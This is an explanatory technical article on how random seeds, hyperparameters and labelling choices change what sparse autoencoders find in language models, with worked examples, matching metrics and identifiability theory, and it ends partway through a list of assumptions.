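# Sensitivity of interpretability findings to random seeds and hyperparameters

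## What is a feature dictionary, and where do chance and choice enter?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network represents and how it computes its outputs. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and training produces a mass of numbers without documentation. Many of the tools researchers have built to interpret those numbers are themselves small networks that have to be trained and set up, so a different random starting point or setting can give a different reading of the same model. Developers now propose to audit models with these tools, so it matters in practice how much the readings differ and whether the differences affect a conclusion.

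A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, each activation has 4,096 entries. An image model holds an activation for each patch of a picture.

Reading a network neuron by neuron works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they usually explain them by superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define superposition as the representation of more features than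 a network has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more features than that must let their directions overlap, and each neuron then helps represent many features. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

### Sparse autoencoders

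If properties lie along directions, and only a few properties are present at any one token, an analyst can search for the directions instead of reading neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, who trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

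$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into $M$ strengths, where $M$ is much larger than $n$ and nearly all the strengths are zero. The decoder multiplies each strength $f_i(x)$ by a direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{dec}$, and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

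The dictionary is the full list of directions, and $M$ is its width. A feature is one direction together with the encoder's rule for when it is active. Some papers call a feature a "latent" to distinguish the learned object from the property it supposedly represents.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give as

$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

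The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more features become active, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the analyst trades for fewer active features. The number of features active on one activation is called L0. Neither term measures whether a feature is meaningful, but researchers hope that directions which can rebuild activations a few at a time will also be ones people can understand.

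SAEs differ mainly in $\sigma$, the function that determines which features stay active. The ReLU version sets negative values to zero, and a penalty on the summed strengths (the L1 norm) pushes the others down. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposed TopK for language models. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the analyst fixes L0 in advance. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets every value below it to zero.

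A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that an activation has two entries, that the property "mentions a dog" has the direction $(1, 0)$, and that "is in French" has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. At a word in a French sentence about a dog, the network holds the activation $(2.2, 1.6)$. Then

$$(2.2,\ 1.6) = 1 \cdot (1,\ 0) + 2 \cdot (0.6,\ 0.8),$$

which means "dog" at strength 1 and "French" at strength 2. Projecting the activation onto the dog direction would give 2.2 instead of 1, because the French direction leans the same way and adds 1.2. The technical name for this is interference, and an encoder has to subtract it. Here the encoder weights $(1, -0.75)$ for "dog" and $(0, 1.25)$ for "French" return exactly 1 and 2. With thousands of overlapping directions an encoder can only approximate this.

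If we replace the French direction with $(0, 1)$, the same activation becomes $2.2 \cdot (1, 0) + 1.6 \cdot (0, 1)$, again with two features and no error. The strengths sum to 3.0 with the first dictionary and 3.8 with the second, so an L1 penalty favours the first. For a TopK SAE with $k = 2$, the loss on this activation is the same for both. Other text gives a reason to prefer the first dictionary, because a French sentence without a dog needs one feature from the first and two from the second. So even when the reconstruction is perfect, the features that an SAE learns depend on the penalty and on the text.

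### How a feature gets its name

Training returns numbered features without names. An analyst names a feature by running text through the model, collecting the passages where the feature is active and looking for what they have in common. Google DeepMind (2024) describes one feature as apparently related to idioms because it is active on "hot" in "hot cakes", "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus" and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head".

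A dictionary can hold millions of features, too many to inspect by hand, so language models now write most of the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens and asked for a short description. One of their tests, called detection, scores a description by how often a language model can use it to correctly tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not.

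The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages with the strongest activations, they often got concise labels that failed to cover the weaker cases. Passages drawn evenly across all strengths could lead to labels too broad to be informative. Two labellers may also disagree outright. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares its labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. Neuronpedia labels one feature as web development instructions, while the new method labels it as the programming language Dart. For another feature, Neuronpedia's label is third-person singular verbs, and the new method's is the word "Hates" in film titles. Text written to fit the Neuronpedia labels failed to activate either feature. Both cases were chosen to showcase the new method, so they establish that such errors happen but not how often.

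In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features at a time while varying the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the label, and the label's wording. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means a feature keeps its score whatever else changes, and 0 means the score carries no information about the feature. When they reworded the labels, the correlation for detection scoring was 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on the other. When they drew new passages at random from the same corpus, it was 0.18 and 0.07. On three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

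Low figures across corpora can reflect differences in subject matter, since a feature for computer code should score differently on an encyclopedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between two corpora of general web text. Low figures can also arise when features hardly differ in quality, though ranking them would then be of little use. None of this is visible in the averages, as the mean detection score on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora.

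### One analysis from start to verdict

One analysis in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) tests whether SAE features in two Qwen3 models can detect toxic text.

Chance enters when the dictionaries are trained, before the analysis begins. A seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, determines the starting weights and the order of the activations. Training proceeds in small steps from the starting weights, so early differences can lead two runs to different dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur under another seed.

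The analyst chooses the remaining settings, which are called hyperparameters when they are fixed before training. The Qwen Team took its training text from in-house data that an outside auditor does not have. It also discarded extremely large activations, which are most common at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the exact cutoff is unspecified, so anyone repeating the training would have to guess it.

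Budget partly determines the number of training tokens. According to *The Geometric Wall* (2026), Google trained the dictionaries of up to 16,000 features in its first Gemma Scope release on 4 billion tokens, and those with a million features on 16 billion. Extrapolating from a rule that Gao and colleagues had fitted to other SAEs, the paper estimates that the widest dictionaries needed about 60 billion. The wide dictionaries in that release were therefore less fully trained than the narrow ones, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of width.

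Then come layer, width and sparsity. For Qwen3-8B alone the release contains 72 dictionaries, one for each of 36 layers with $k$ at 50 and again at 100. Width affects how finely a dictionary divides its subject matter, since a wider one may hold several narrow features in place of a broad one. Two expert teams working on comparable models settled these matters differently:

| Choice | *Qwen-Scope* | McDougall and colleagues |
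|---|---|---|
| Training text | In-house pretraining data | Text like that used to pretrain Gemma 3 |
| Place in the network | Residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds) | Residual stream and the outputs of both sublayers |
| Rule for activity | TopK | JumpReLU |
| Width | 32,000 to 128,000 | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Active features (L0) | 50 or 100 | Targets from 10 to 150 |
| Excluded from training | Activations of extreme size | Start, end and padding tokens |

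McDougall and colleagues state that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of quality. With an agreed measure, analysts could tune their settings to it and perhaps converge.

With the dictionaries in hand, the Qwen Team took 4,000 English texts from a published corpus, half of them with the label "toxic" and half "clean". A feature counts as firing on a text if its activation exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ at any token, and the team set $\epsilon$ to zero. Each feature $f$ then gets the score

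$$\Delta_f = \Pr(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - \Pr(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean}).$$

The detector uses the one, two, five or ten highest-scoring features at a layer and flags a text as toxic if any of them fires. On 1,000 further texts, the detector at the best layer reached an F1 above 0.90 in both models. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1.) The conclusion is that a few features carry a strong signal of toxicity.

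This half of the work also involves choices, including what the people who labelled the corpus counted as toxic. In a TopK SAE, a feature rises above the threshold of zero only if it is among the $k$ strongest, so choosing a $k$ of 50 or 100 changes how readily features fire. Every feature is also more likely to fire on a long text, because one token is enough. The figure of 0.90 comes from the layer that scored best on the test texts, which biases it upwards somewhat, although *Qwen-Scope* also offers a way to pick promising layers beforehand.

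Analysts must also decide what counts as a finding. An F1 of 0.75, or a detector that needs ten features instead of one, might satisfy one analyst and not another. The detector works without names for its features, but an auditor who wanted to report that a feature stands for threats and not for swearing would have to label it, and the report would then also depend on labels, which are unstable too.

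### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

Measurement science distinguishes two kinds of agreement, repeatability and reproducibility. In the international vocabulary kept by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a *repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period. For reproducibility, JCGM allows different locations, operators and measuring systems, and adds that a specification should list what changed and what did not.

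Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same analyst repeats a measurement under the same conditions. For example, a thermometer's readings are repeatable if a nurse takes a patient's temperature three times in five minutes and gets 38.2 degrees each time.

Reproducibility is agreement between results that different analysts or laboratories get with their own instruments. The temperature reading is reproducible if a second clinic, using its own thermometer, also measures 38.2 degrees.

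A result is valid if it matches what it is meant to measure. If two clinics buy thermometers from a batch that reads one degree too high, their readings will agree at 38.2 when the patient's temperature is really 37.2.

Retraining an SAE with a new seed and everything else unchanged tests repeatability. Fixing the seed can reproduce the output exactly, which makes the computation easy to check but doesn't show what another seed would have produced. An audit has to meet a higher standard because its verdict, or statement about a model, goes to people who did not run the analysis, such as a regulator or a customer. The verdict depends on which auditor the client hired if a second auditor with equally defensible settings would have reported the opposite.

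Auditors can also agree with each other and be wrong. Two teams that download the same dictionary, or label its features with the same language model, share any errors in that dictionary or those labels. Common quality checks may miss these errors. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting point scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Two auditors who relied on those evaluations could both approve a dictionary that was still largely random.

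## How much do dictionaries trained with different seeds differ?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same settings but different seeds may list similar features in different orders. The order is arbitrary, since shuffling an SAE's features doesn't change what it computes as long as each encoder row moves with its decoder column. To measure how much the two dictionaries agree, an analyst therefore has to pair up their features and decide how similar a pair must be to count as one feature.

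### Pairing the features

The standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Most studies compare decoder directions, and some also compare encoder directions.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature of the first dictionary with the most similar feature of the second, even if that feature is already in another pair. One-to-one matching allows each feature in only one pair, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose features A and B in one dictionary have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with feature C in the other, and 0.2 and 0.3 with feature D. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A and B with C, so both look well matched. One-to-one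 matching pairs A with C and B with D, because their total (0.9 + 0.3) is higher than the total for A with D and B with C (0.2 + 0.8), so B is poorly matched.

One-to-one matching is slow and needs a lot of memory. For dictionaries of 131,000 features, it took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes, according to a blog post by the research group EleutherAI. But the choice of method seems to matter little on real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got almost identical sets of matched features from the two methods in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a study of 96 runs on GPT-2.

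The usual threshold for calling a feature shared is a cosine of 0.7. EleutherAI chose it because it excludes over 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder directions best match different features in the other dictionary. The threshold is demanding in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, and the best of 32,768 random candidates reaches only about 0.15. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two features can pass the test and still differ noticeably in direction.

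### How many features recur

Most later work starts from an experiment by Paulo and Belrose (2026) in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, at the output of its sixth MLP (a sublayer that processes each token separately). Each dictionary had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between the two dictionaries, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By that rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features.

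The cosines fell into two clusters, one high and one low, so the result isn't due only to the choice of cutoff. The exact percentage is less reliable, because EleutherAI's earlier post reported 53% for the same layer, width and amount of text, using almost the same rule.

Adding seven more seeds gave nine dictionaries and 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, independently, only about 1% (0.58 to the eighth power) would still lack a counterpart after eight comparisons. So features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, with some appearing in run after run and a large minority almost never reappearing. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to the decline and found that it levels off above zero, which would mean that some features never have a counterpart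 however many seeds one adds. Nine runs are little data for that extrapolation.

The lowest figure comes from the largest model they tested. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, from Meta, shared only 30%. These dictionaries were also four times as wide as the ones for Pythia, and Paulo and Belrose found that width alone lowers the overlap, so one can't put the drop down to the size of the model. In separate experiments on Pythia they changed one setting at a time:

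- Wider dictionaries overlapped less.
- A larger $k$ also reduced the overlap.
- Longer training increased it.
- The overlap was about the same across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs (a variant that computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly), both trained with an L1 penalty, shared more features between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at comparable sparsity. Earlier studies found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds on GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries.

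These figures all probably understate how much two independent analysts' dictionaries would differ, because the runs used the same text in the same order. An undisclosed shared seed can also lead researchers to underestimate the differences. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in its first Gemma Scope release with the same seed. Other researchers had matched features across neighbouring layers of that release with good results, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed helped.

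Many orphan features, which fail to recur in another run, have descriptions that work, so discarding them all as noise would lose information. One Pythia run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on the detection test. Its assigned partner in the other run, at a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to characters embedded in longer words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for the contrast between the two descriptions. Across the whole dictionary, features that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, though a significant fraction of those found in a single run also scored well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any one run misses some interpretable features.

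However, a good description is weak evidence that a feature reflects something in the model, since largely random dictionaries can also score well on interpretability. The partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. An analyst can't tell from the description alone whether a readable orphan is a real property that the other run missed or a direction that happens to catch a describable set of tokens.

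### Average agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, take a more hopeful view. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of $M$ features each, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left|\cos\!\left(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|,$$

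where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. In words, the Hungarian algorithm pairs the decoder directions, and PW-MCC is the average cosine of the pairs, ignoring sign. For TopK SAEs it came to 0.82 on Pythia 160M and 0.79 on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Song and colleagues therefore argue that high consistency is attainable with the right architecture and training.

An average of 0.80 and a share of 42% look further apart than they need be. Suppose that 60% of the pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the other 40% have a cosine of 0.575. Then

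$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.575 = 0.57 + 0.23 = 0.80.$$

From the same pairs, one could describe these dictionaries as 80% consistent or say that two in five features fail to recur. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in practice. Its dictionaries on Pythia 70M had an average best-match cosine of 0.79, while 64% of features had a counterpart in both of two other runs. The gap can be larger: if every pair had a cosine of 0.69, PW-MCC would be 0.69 but no features would count as shared.

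The arithmetic doesn't account for the whole gap. Song and colleagues also report how the cosines spread out for a TopK SAE on Pythia, and 83% of the pairs lie above 0.58. Given an average of 0.82, between 54% and 83% of the pairs must lie above 0.7, and even the lower bound is above 42%. Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which requires the encoders to agree as well, explains part of the remaining difference. The settings probably explain some of it too. Song and colleagues used half the width and a $k$ of 20, and both narrow dictionaries and a small $k$ go with more overlap in Paulo and Belrose's own experiments. But they also trained on far less text, 500 million tokens, which should have reduced the overlap.

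Their data also support using cosines as a sign of shared meaning. They had a language model describe the features in each pair and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. Each average is based on 20 sampled pairs, and the top group is too broad to show whether 0.7 is the right threshold.

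Common features matched much better than rare ones. Features active on fewer than 2.4 of every million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while the few active on more than 26,700 per million reached 0.96. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour may therefore depend on the least reproducible features, and an average over the whole dictionary would hide their weaker agreement.

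High agreement between runs is of little use if they agree on the wrong directions, so Song and colleagues compared agreement with accuracy on artificial data built from a known list of directions. When the SAE had exactly as many features as there were true directions, a TopK SAE recovered them with an average cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for a ReLU SAE, and agreement between runs tracked accuracy. It tracked accuracy less closely when the SAE had 160 features for 80 true directions. The best matches to the true directions still averaged 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Each run had several good candidates for the same true direction, and these differed between runs. A low agreement score can therefore mean that both dictionaries are wrong, or that both are nearly right and partly redundant.

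### Is TopK more stable than ReLU, or less?

On one point the two groups contradict each other. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU SAEs. Song and colleagues found TopK the most stable of seven architectures and ReLU the least, on both of their models. Five of the seven scored as follows. (BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of activations, where TopK fixes it for each one.)

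| PW-MCC between seeds | Pythia 160M, 16,384 features | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The conflict is easy to miss. In their 2025 preprint, Song and colleagues attribute the 30% overlap on Llama to standard SAEs, but it came from TopK SAEs. They dropped the attribution in the published version.

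Tuning is one possible reason ReLU came last. Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings for each architecture and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so they compared the architectures at their best settings, not at equal sparsity. For ReLU on Pythia, the best setting was the strongest penalty they tried, so an even stronger one might have scored higher. On Gemma, however, the best penalty was in the middle of the range, and ReLU still came last.

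Dead features, which are almost never active, are another possible explanation. The ReLU dictionaries on Pythia contained more of them than the TopK ones. A dead feature gets little or no training, so nothing makes it point the same way in two runs, and it lowers the average. But dead features can't be the whole explanation either. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared the two architectures on DINOv2, an image model, with about 30 active features and no dead ones in either. TopK still had a higher average cosine between seeds, at 0.88 against 0.75 for ReLU.

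The remaining possible explanation is the measure. The results in favour of TopK all use an average cosine, while those in favour of ReLU use the strict count, which also requires the encoders to agree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) also found higher overlap for ReLU in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, where they applied Paulo and Belrose's rule to SAEs on Gemma 2 2B trained on 50 million and on 500 million tokens. The ReLU dictionaries shared 47% of their features and the BatchTopK dictionaries 29%, even though the ReLU ones were four times as wide. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment varied the amount of data and not the seed. Still, the pattern would make sense if TopK training reproduced decoder directions well and encoder directions less well. Nobody seems to have tested that, though computing both measures on one set of dictionaries, trained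 at equal sparsity, would be an easy way to do so. Until then, an auditor has no good grounds for choosing either architecture for its stability.

### Sparsity and the length of training

The evidence on the effect of $k$ within TopK SAEs is more consistent. Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia 70M with three seeds and three values of $k$, again with the same text in the same order. They called a feature stable if its nearest neighbour in each of the other two runs had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at a $k$ of 64, 56% at 128 and 3% at 256.

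The collapse at $k = 256$ is partly due to dead features, which made up 69% of that dictionary and less than 2% of the others. But only about 16% of the features that fired were stable. A looser threshold, set from the similarities of random pairs, raised the matches to no more than 15% of the dictionary. Activations in Pythia 70M have 512 dimensions, so a $k$ of 256 lets the SAE use half as many features as there are dimensions, which is hardly sparse. The result at this extreme setting therefore gives little evidence about the values analysts normally use.

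Longer training made features more stable across seeds at the two smaller values of $k$. At $k = 64$, the proportion of stable features rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion, excluding features that rarely fired or matched in only one of the other runs.

The usual quality check would not have given a warning. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstruct activations about as well as one trained on 500 million. The dictionaries were still far apart, as the share of features that each smaller run had in common with the 500-million-token run shows:

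| Training tokens | BatchTopK, 16,000 features | ReLU, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even these figures may make the method look more consistent across seeds than it is. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same position number in both ReLU dictionaries. If the runs had started from independent weights, the chance of such a match would be about 1 in 65,000 for each pair, so they very probably started from the same weights.

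Some of the weaker matches paired unrelated features. One pair, with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, linked a feature for medical words, particularly about cancer, to a feature for mathematical expressions and code. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder both produced this pair. The algorithm has to give every feature a partner, even if the best one available is unrelated.

Reconstruction quality can level off early because many different sets of directions reconstruct the activations about equally well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

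### Why a score needs a random baseline

How low can agreement be while reconstruction looks finished? To answer that, one has to know what two unrelated dictionaries would score, and the answer is not zero. Each feature picks its best match out of thousands of candidates, and the best of thousands of random directions will lean its way a little. For $M$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, the highest cosine with a given direction is somewhat under

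$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{n}}.$$

The baseline cosine rises with the width of the dictionary and falls with the dimension of the activations. With 32,768 features in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.15. In a small model with 128 dimensions, it can be about 0.30. An average cosine of 0.30 would therefore indicate some agreement in the 768-dimensional model but none in the smaller one.

Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, applied such a baseline to a 128-dimensional transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Agreement then rose for over a thousand epochs and levelled off at an average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in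 Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that, with limited computation, reconstruction can look complete while the dictionaries' similarity is within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement on when the features are active and what they do lagged behind.

A high agreement score early in training can be just as misleading. Some training recipes restart features that have stopped firing. In Liu's runs, restarting them raised agreement to 0.89 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of runs without restarts. An analyst who measured at epoch 10 would have mistaken an artefact of the recipe for excellent reproducibility.

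Liu also found that, with enough training, dictionaries of very different widths on Pythia 410M all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value. This suggests that some of the instability of wide dictionaries comes from too little training, which fits the finding of *The Geometric Wall* that the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on too few tokens. The size of this effect is unclear because multiples of the baseline are hard to compare. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the arithmetic model, with a baseline of 0.30, can score at most 3.3 times random, whereas a larger model with a lower baseline can score higher. It would be better to report both the raw score and the baseline.

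The baseline matters less for the count of shared features. Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other, and found that no pair exceeded 0.7. The 42% and 30% of features that Paulo and Belrose found to be shared therefore reflect real agreement, as does a PW-MCC of 0.80.

### Spotting the stable features from one run

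Training several dictionaries to see which features recur multiplies the compute an analysis needs. Lim and colleagues tested whether stable features can be identified from a single run. They computed six statistics for each feature, such as how often and how strongly it is active, and fitted a simple classifier to predict which features were stable across seeds. The classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. At a $k$ of 64, the classifier scored 0.87.

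How often a feature is active was a poor predictor by itself, at 0.61. Song and colleagues report a strong effect of frequency, but their figures are averages over groups of features. Within most groups, the cosines varied so widely that a feature's frequency does little to predict its cosine.

The best single predictor of whether a feature would recur, at 0.82, was neighbour crowding, which Lim and colleagues define as the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they reasoned that every run should have to find an isolated direction but could find different directions in a crowded region.

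A feature in a crowded region could pass the 0.7 test by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when the features are active. Matched features from different runs were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was 0.03 or less. The agreement was closest in the most crowded regions.

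Ideally, an auditor could fit the classifier once, on a model with several runs, and then apply it to other models. A classifier trained on Pythia 70M did almost as well on Pythia 160M and 410M as classifiers fitted to those models directly. On GPT-2 it scored 0.77 after the statistics were rescaled to suit the new model, but without rescaling it scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing. It also transferred poorly from an early stage of training to a late one, with a score of 0.70. Every run used text in the same order, so the classifier predicts which features survive a change of starting weights. Whether those features would also survive a change in the order of the text is untested.

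## Why do runs on the same data learn different features?

Changing the starting weights can lead to a different dictionary in two ways. Training may stop short of the best dictionary, at a point that depends on where it began. Alternatively, several dictionaries may fit the activations equally well, so the data don't determine which one is learned. Both probably happen, but the second seems to explain more of the disagreement between runs.

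### Where training can get stuck

Training converges when no small change to the weights lowers the loss. If the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped, every such point would have the lowest possible loss. An SAE's loss isn't convex, because it depends on products of encoder and decoder weights and because features switch on and off.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Two properties have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and never occur together. The SAE has two features and may use one at a time, so it could give each property its own feature and reach a loss of zero. But suppose that early in training the first feature responds to both properties and the second to neither. The best direction for the first feature is then $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which the SAE outputs for both properties.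 The squared error is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$ for each, or 1 in total. Adjusting only the decoder or only the encoder doesn't reduce the loss. The second feature never fires, so it gets no signal to change, and the run ends with one polysemantic feature and one dead one.

Tang and colleagues prove that such points are common. Whenever an encoder can divide the true features among the SAE's features so that at least one SAE feature represents several true ones, there is a point where the loss is above zero and changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower it. Changing both at once might still lower the loss at some of these points, and the randomness of training can push a run off them, so the theorem doesn't show how often real runs stall. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting dead features after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss, which suggests that ordinary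 training does stall to some extent.

Runs with different seeds learn different features but have nearly the same reconstruction error. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, five SAEs on GPT-2 shared only 46% of their features on average, but their errors, excluding the one direction that dominates GPT-2's activations, had a standard deviation of about 0.2% of the mean. The runs may well have stopped at different local optima, but these were about equally good, so the features don't seem to differ mainly because some runs got stuck in worse ones.

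### What would force a single answer

A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data and meets the criteria, up to reordering and rescaling its features. Low error doesn't guarantee this uniqueness. Tang and colleagues show an SAE that reaches almost zero loss on artificial data with four true directions, though none of its learned directions matches any of them. Only sparsity could rule out such solutions, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which it does.

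The main one is the spark condition. Write $A$ for the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and call a list of strengths $f$ "$k$-sparse" if at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition at level $k$ if, for all $k$-sparse $f$ and $f'$,

$$A f = A f' \;\Longrightarrow\; f = f'.$$

This condition means that no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most $k$ features. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, where one direction is a linear combination of the others. Two such descriptions differ in at most $2k$ features, so the condition holds exactly when the spark exceeds $2k$. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that computing the spark is NP-hard. No known method does it efficiently, so checking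 the condition on a large dictionary is impractical.

Song and colleagues build their case for consistent features on a uniqueness theorem that they adapt from Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* For a dictionary of $M$ features, the theorem says that there is a set of

$$N = k \binom{M}{k}^2$$

$k$-sparse lists of strengths $f_1, \dots, f_N$ with the following property. Suppose that two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ both satisfy the spark condition, and that both reproduce the same $N$ activations exactly, so that $A f_i = A' f'_i$ for every $i$, with every $f'_i$ also $k$-sparse. Then

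$$A' = A P R,$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $R$ rescales them. The two dictionaries contain the same features.

When $k = 1$, each activation is a multiple of a single direction, so any dictionary that explains it with one feature must contain that direction. When $k$ is larger, each combination of $k$ features spans a small subspace. If the data contain enough examples of every combination, any other dictionary that explains them with $k$ features per activation must reproduce all those subspaces. The subspaces intersect along the individual feature directions, as two planes meet in a line, so the other dictionary must contain those directions too.

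Real SAEs fall short of each of the theorem's assumptions:

- **Exact sparsity.** A TopK SAE never uses more than $k$ features. But the theorem also needs every activation to be a sum of at most $k$ directions, and nobody knows whether a language model's activations are.
- **Zero reconstruction error.** With $k$ at 64, the SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* left between 12% and 33% of the variance unexplained, again leaving out each model's dominant direction.
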